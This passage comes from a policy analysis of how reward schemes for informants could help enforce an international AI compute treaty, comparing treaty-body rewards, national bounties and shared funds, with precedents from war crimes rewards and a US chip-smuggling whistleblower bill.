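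That calculation overstates the clause's value, because a treaty also restrains states that would never have cheated, and that benefit is lost if the talks fail. But detection can matter more than the calculation implies. In the numerical version of Coe and Vaynman's model, State A needed a detection rate of at least 62.5% to deter cheating. If satellites and chip records alone gave 55% and insiders raised this to 65%, the treaty might not be worth signing without the insiders. If the other methods already gave 80%, negotiators should drop the clause as soon as it caused trouble in the talks.

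#### When a treaty-body reward might pass

The parties would first have to agree to inspections of undeclared sites. They would probably also want a short list of breaches that earn a reward and a rule against treating a report as proof. State B would need enough votes on the council to feel safe from harassment, but not so many that it could protect a hidden cluster.

If payment still looked too provocative, the parties could begin with interviews and legal protection and leave rewards until later. The test ban negotiators postponed two similar disputes. China and Pakistan wanted the treaty to have its own satellites, which most countries did not want to pay for, so Ramaker left them out but allowed the council to add them by consensus. China also wanted to keep the right to conduct nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. The final text lets a review conference consider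 the idea, but a change would need unanimous agreement there and again at an amendment conference, which Acronym considered a remote prospect.

Proposing a delay can therefore be a way to reject rewards without saying so. If supporters of rewards accept a delay, they should ask for payments to begin automatically on a fixed date unless a large majority votes to stop them. Requiring consensus to begin payments would let State B block them for as long as it stayed in the treaty.

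#### When a state might tolerate a national bounty

States are most likely to accept a national bounty if the treaty does not mention it. If State A offered one, State B could then denounce the offer and arrest anyone who responded, without having to decide whether A had broken the agreement. B is more likely to take no further action if A directs the offer at chip dealers and contractors abroad, and if B gains enough from the treaty to tolerate the insult. A would also have to tolerate similar offers to its own engineers from China or another state, which the United States would find hard.

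The timing of the offer also matters. If A had advertised its bounty before the talks began, B would at least know about it when deciding whether to sign. A new bounty a year into the treaty would suggest that A had stopped trusting the inspectors.

B might instead demand an end to public bounties in exchange for accepting treaty-body rewards. A would give up fairly little by agreeing if the inspectorate's interviews worked. B could easily check that the advertisements had stopped, but it could not check whether the CIA was still paying informants in secret, and would probably assume that it was.

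## Arrangements that combine national money with international control

A government can fund rewards for informants and let an international body control some of the later steps. For example, if State A gave up its public bounty in exchange for treaty-body rewards, the money it had set aside could still pay informants.

One government could promise the money and let the inspectorate decide whether an informant has earned it. Each government could instead reward people who report violations by its own companies. Or all the parties could pay into a fund held by the inspectorate and suspend their national bounties while the treaty is in force.

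| | State A pays on the inspectorate's finding | Each state pays for reports on its own companies | Shared fund, national bounties suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | State A | The company's own government, out of the fine | All the parties, in advance |
| Who receives the report | The inspectorate | The company's own government | The inspectorate |
| Who can block payment | State A, or any government that can stop an inspection | The company's own government | Any government that can stop an inspection |

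### Rewards for catching war crimes suspects

The United States has long offered its own money to help international courts catch suspects. In January 2001, the State Department's spokesman announced rewards of up to $5 million for information that led to a suspect's transfer to the UN's Rwanda tribunal or conviction there (Boucher, 2001, *Rewards Program for International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda*).

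Congress extended the War Crimes Rewards Program to the International Criminal Court and other tribunals in January 2013. *U.S. Cash Rewards Program to Include International Criminal Court Arrests* (Trahan, 2013) explains that the new law covered only foreign nationals. The United States had not joined the court and its laws banned funding it directly, but the program allowed Washington to pay people who helped the court.

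The State Department soon offered up to $5 million each for Joseph Kony and two other leaders of the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, and for the commander of a rebel group in the Democratic Republic of Congo, VOA reported. The results are hard to judge. Supporters of a later bill, quoted on the website Causes, said the programme had led to the arrest of fugitives from the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, but gave no figures for arrests or payments. Dominic Ongwen, one of the two other Lord's Resistance Army leaders, surrendered in 2015 and the court convicted him in 2021, but his surrender does not show that the reward worked.

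The court has no say over payment. The State Department runs the scheme, and the attorney general must agree to any reward in a matter that falls under federal criminal law, according to LegalFix's *Department of State rewards program*.

#### A reward for missing chips

The court limits what the United States can buy, because it names the suspect first. An AI inspectorate could similarly limit a reward by naming missing chips. Suppose sales records show that 1,600 chips reached a dealer in State B, but State B has not declared any of them. The inspectorate publishes the serial numbers, and State A offers $10 million for the address of the building that holds the chips. The engineer gives the address to the inspectorate, which finds the chips and tells State A that claim number 17 has succeeded. State A sends the money through the inspectorate and never learns who she is.

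This largely answers the objection that A might be using its bounty to buy B's technology, because A receives no files and questions nobody. It also means the inspectorate doesn't have to pay the award. A government outside the treaty could contribute too, as the United States did for a court it never joined.

B would still see A offering money only to B's citizens. B might object less if it could fund rewards for chips that went missing in A. The method also does little to enforce the 10²⁴ cap. If B broke the cap at a declared site, no chips would be missing, so the inspectorate would have nothing to publish.

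#### When the payer turns against the court

Under this arrangement, the engineer needs A and the inspectorate to stay on good terms until she is paid. The American programme shows that relying on this can turn out badly.

In 2025 the State Department eliminated the office that ran the war crimes rewards. Three members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio in a letter that September who would manage the rewards. The following March, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) gave the under secretary for arms control authority over the rewards that the department's narcotics bureau had managed, but did not mention the war crimes rewards.

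Rubio then announced a government-wide campaign to dismantle the court, according to *The US Should Seek Ways to Support the ICC*, a response from Georgetown University's GIWPS. On 9 October 2026, the United States sanctioned the court itself. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reported that Washington would allow the transactions needed to keep the court running for 180 days. Member countries were to use that time to make progress on American complaints, chiefly that the court claims jurisdiction over Americans and Israelis. Goodman and Watt (2026) pointed out in *Proposed U.S. Sanctions Against the ICC Could Lead to Detainees’ Release* that people now in the court's custody could go free if the sanctions destroy it.

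The war crimes rewards may still formally exist, but an informant could hardly count on being paid for helping to deliver someone to the court. The US government still offers rewards for other purposes. In November it offered up to $50 million for information on three leaders of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, according to a State Department announcement reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *November 5, 2026* (2026).

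Other governments can still offer money to help enforce the court's warrants. In October the Philippines offered a bounty for one of its own senators, a former police chief who had led a previous president's anti-drug crackdown, according to AFP's *Philippines puts bounty on Duterte's fugitive drug-war enforcer* (2026). The court had ordered his arrest nearly a year earlier. A later government in State B might likewise pay an engineer for evidence against its predecessor, but she could wait a long time.

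The risk of a quarrel between A and the inspectorate makes an offer less attractive from the start. In an earlier example, the engineer had a 56% chance that inspectors would confirm her report. If there is also a 30% chance that A will fall out with the inspectorate and refuse to pay, her chance of payment drops to 39%. If she values the risk of prison at minus $4 million and her moral motive at $1 million, the smallest reward that would persuade her rises from about $5.4 million to $7.7 million. A could avoid most of this increase by depositing the money with the inspectorate before advertising the reward.

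A deposit would not protect people who had reported on A. The Federal Register notice also lists three Palestinian human rights organisations that the United States sanctioned in September 2025 for taking part in the court's efforts to investigate or prosecute people whom Washington protects. If A turned against the AI inspectorate, it might punish the inspectorate's informants in the same way.

### Rewards for reporting one's own companies

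A government may be willing to pay its own engineers for reporting violations even if it would never let a rival pay them. On 20 May 2026, the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports. The bill is meant to keep American chips from reaching China illegally, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

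A House committee had already approved a version by 43 votes to 1. The Senate's bill went to the House, which was holding it at the desk without a vote as of the last action listed in wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. If it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would give informants 10 to 30% of the fine that the Commerce Department collects. Foreigners could claim the reward, and anyone could report anonymously at first. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, to open an investigation. Informants would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury, and the department could bar people who repeatedly sent reports that were not credible. An employee who lost her job for reporting could sue for reinstatement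 and double her lost pay.

Suppose State B has a similar law for breaches of the AI treaty, and a company there has hidden the 1,600 chips from B's regulators. If B fines the company $50 million, about what the chips cost, the engineer receives between $5 million and $15 million. She is helping her own government enforce its law, so she risks her career but probably not prison. State A does not have to recruit anyone, and no foreign official has to enter an office or approve a payment. This arrangement should appeal to an American administration that rejects global governance of AI.

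It would do less for State A, which learns about the violation only if B chooses to tell it. The American bill allows but does not require the Commerce Department to share reports with foreign law enforcement authorities. A treaty could require B to send the inspectorate a copy of every report, with the informant's name removed.

The bill's waiting period for compliance staff and internal auditors would also be too long for AI. They usually cannot claim an award until 120 days after raising the matter inside the company. In that time, 1,600 chips could perform about 17 times as much computation as the example treaty allows.

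#### When a government protects a company

A country may be reluctant to fine a company that matters to its economy or its army. American investigators have spent more than two years on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company they suspect of sending Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 and the Justice Department later took the lead, but no charges were public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Singapore asked for help in September 2025 and complained that it received "limited information or assistance".

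Most of what newspapers have reported about the handling of the case comes from unnamed officials, and the Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Complicated smuggling cases can take years anyway. But if the new law had been in force, someone who reported Megaspeed in 2024 would probably still be waiting for a fine to share in. Like Singapore, State A could end up depending on another government for news of an investigation.

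A flat award would help. B could agree to pay a fixed sum once the inspectorate had found the chips, whether or not B ever collected a fine.

#### When the government is the violator

No such adjustment works if B's government owns the secret site or told the company to build it. The engineer would then be reporting the violation to the people responsible for it. B's regulator could declare her report not credible and fine nobody, so her 30% share would be worth nothing. If B did fine one of its own agencies, it would only be moving public money from one account to another. B's security service would also know that someone had disclosed the site.

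The engineer may not know whether the government is involved, because a private company's secret site could look much the same to her whether or not ministers had approved it. If the company acted alone, she risks only her career, like the earlier engineer in an open country, for whom a $5 million reward with an even chance of payment made reporting worth $2.5 million. If the government is behind the site, she will not be paid, and her report will alert the people who would arrest her. She still values reporting at $1 million on moral grounds, but an even chance of a prison term as bad as losing $20 million subtracts $10 million, for a total of minus $9 million.

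On these figures, she should stay silent if she thinks there is more than about a 22% chance that the government is involved. A reward meant only for company violations could therefore fail even when the company acted alone, because its staff cannot be sure that it did. The treaty could let her report to the inspectorate and still claim the domestic award. Inspectors could then visit the site before telling B's regulator what she had said.

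### A shared fund and a promise to suspend bounties

A treaty-body reward would already use members' money. With a shared fund, each member would also promise not to advertise its own bounties while the treaty is in force.

Without that promise, governments could outbid the inspectorate. If the inspectorate pays $10 million for the address of the hidden chips and State A pays $15 million, an engineer who cares mainly about money will write to A. The inspectorate might hear nothing, or might see only the parts of her report that A chose to share. Other members would have little reason to keep paying into a fund that a richer state could outbid.

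American law already allows the State Department to offer joint rewards with foreign governments, according to LegalFix, but the treaty would have to go further and give the inspectorate the money in advance. Suppose A and B each pay in $2 million when they join, and the other members pay a combined $6 million. When the engineer reports the 1,600 chips, inspectors ask her only for evidence of a breach, then confirm that the chips are there. A separate panel then awards her the $10 million. B would struggle to call the award a foreign bribe, because it helped fund the reward for exposing its own breach.

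This arrangement removes more objections than either of the other combinations. A's intentions matter less because A does not choose what to buy, and the engineer need not report to a government that may be the violator. Small states benefit as much as rich ones. But if B can veto the inspection, the panel has nothing to confirm. The inspectorate also cannot offer the engineer a country to live in, and it still needs the same protection for its sources.

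The money would not be entirely safe either. The American sanctions on the International Criminal Court block any of its assets that come under US jurisdiction, and the Treasury had to make exemptions for the court's computer services and pension plan. If the United States left an AI treaty, it could block the inspectorate's assets in the same way. The fund should therefore be held in several countries and currencies, so that if any one government blocked the part it could reach, enough would remain to pay an award.

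#### Ending a bounty and bringing it back

If A had offered a bounty before the treaty, some informants might still be waiting to be paid. A should still pay them, because future informants would notice if it did not. A could also give the inspectorate what it had learned about B's chip clusters, in a form that did not identify anyone. Inspectors could compare this information with B's first declaration, which would arrive when they knew least about what B had.

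The treaty would have to specify when A could advertise its bounty again. Reasonable grounds would be B's withdrawal, its refusal to let staff meet inspectors, or its refusal to admit inspectors to a site after the council had approved a visit. An accusation alone should not be enough, because A could then restart the bounty whenever it liked.

The threat of a new bounty might discourage B from obstructing inspectors, but probably not by much. B could have spent years shrinking its secret team, which in the earlier example cut A's chance of hearing from anyone to 37%. B might accept that risk more readily than an inspection of the right building. B would probably worry more about how the other members would react to its refusal than about the bounty.

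Trading away bounties could also encourage governments to create them. If A expects to win concessions by suspending an offer, it has a reason to advertise one before the talks. Any restrictions B imposed on its engineers in response might outlast A's advertisements. Negotiators could reduce A's incentive to advertise by asking both sides to promise early on not to start public bounties during the talks.

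The parties would also need to agree on what counts as a bounty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report breaches of American export law, including foreigners such as an employee of a Chinese company who reported smuggled chips. Washington would call that domestic law enforcement, while Beijing might see an American offer to Chinese insiders. A ban on bounties broad enough to satisfy Beijing could end rewards for the freight agents and chip dealers most able to reveal an undeclared cluster. The treaty could allow these payments if the government offering them sent the inspectorate any information about an undeclared site and refused to pay for model designs or code.
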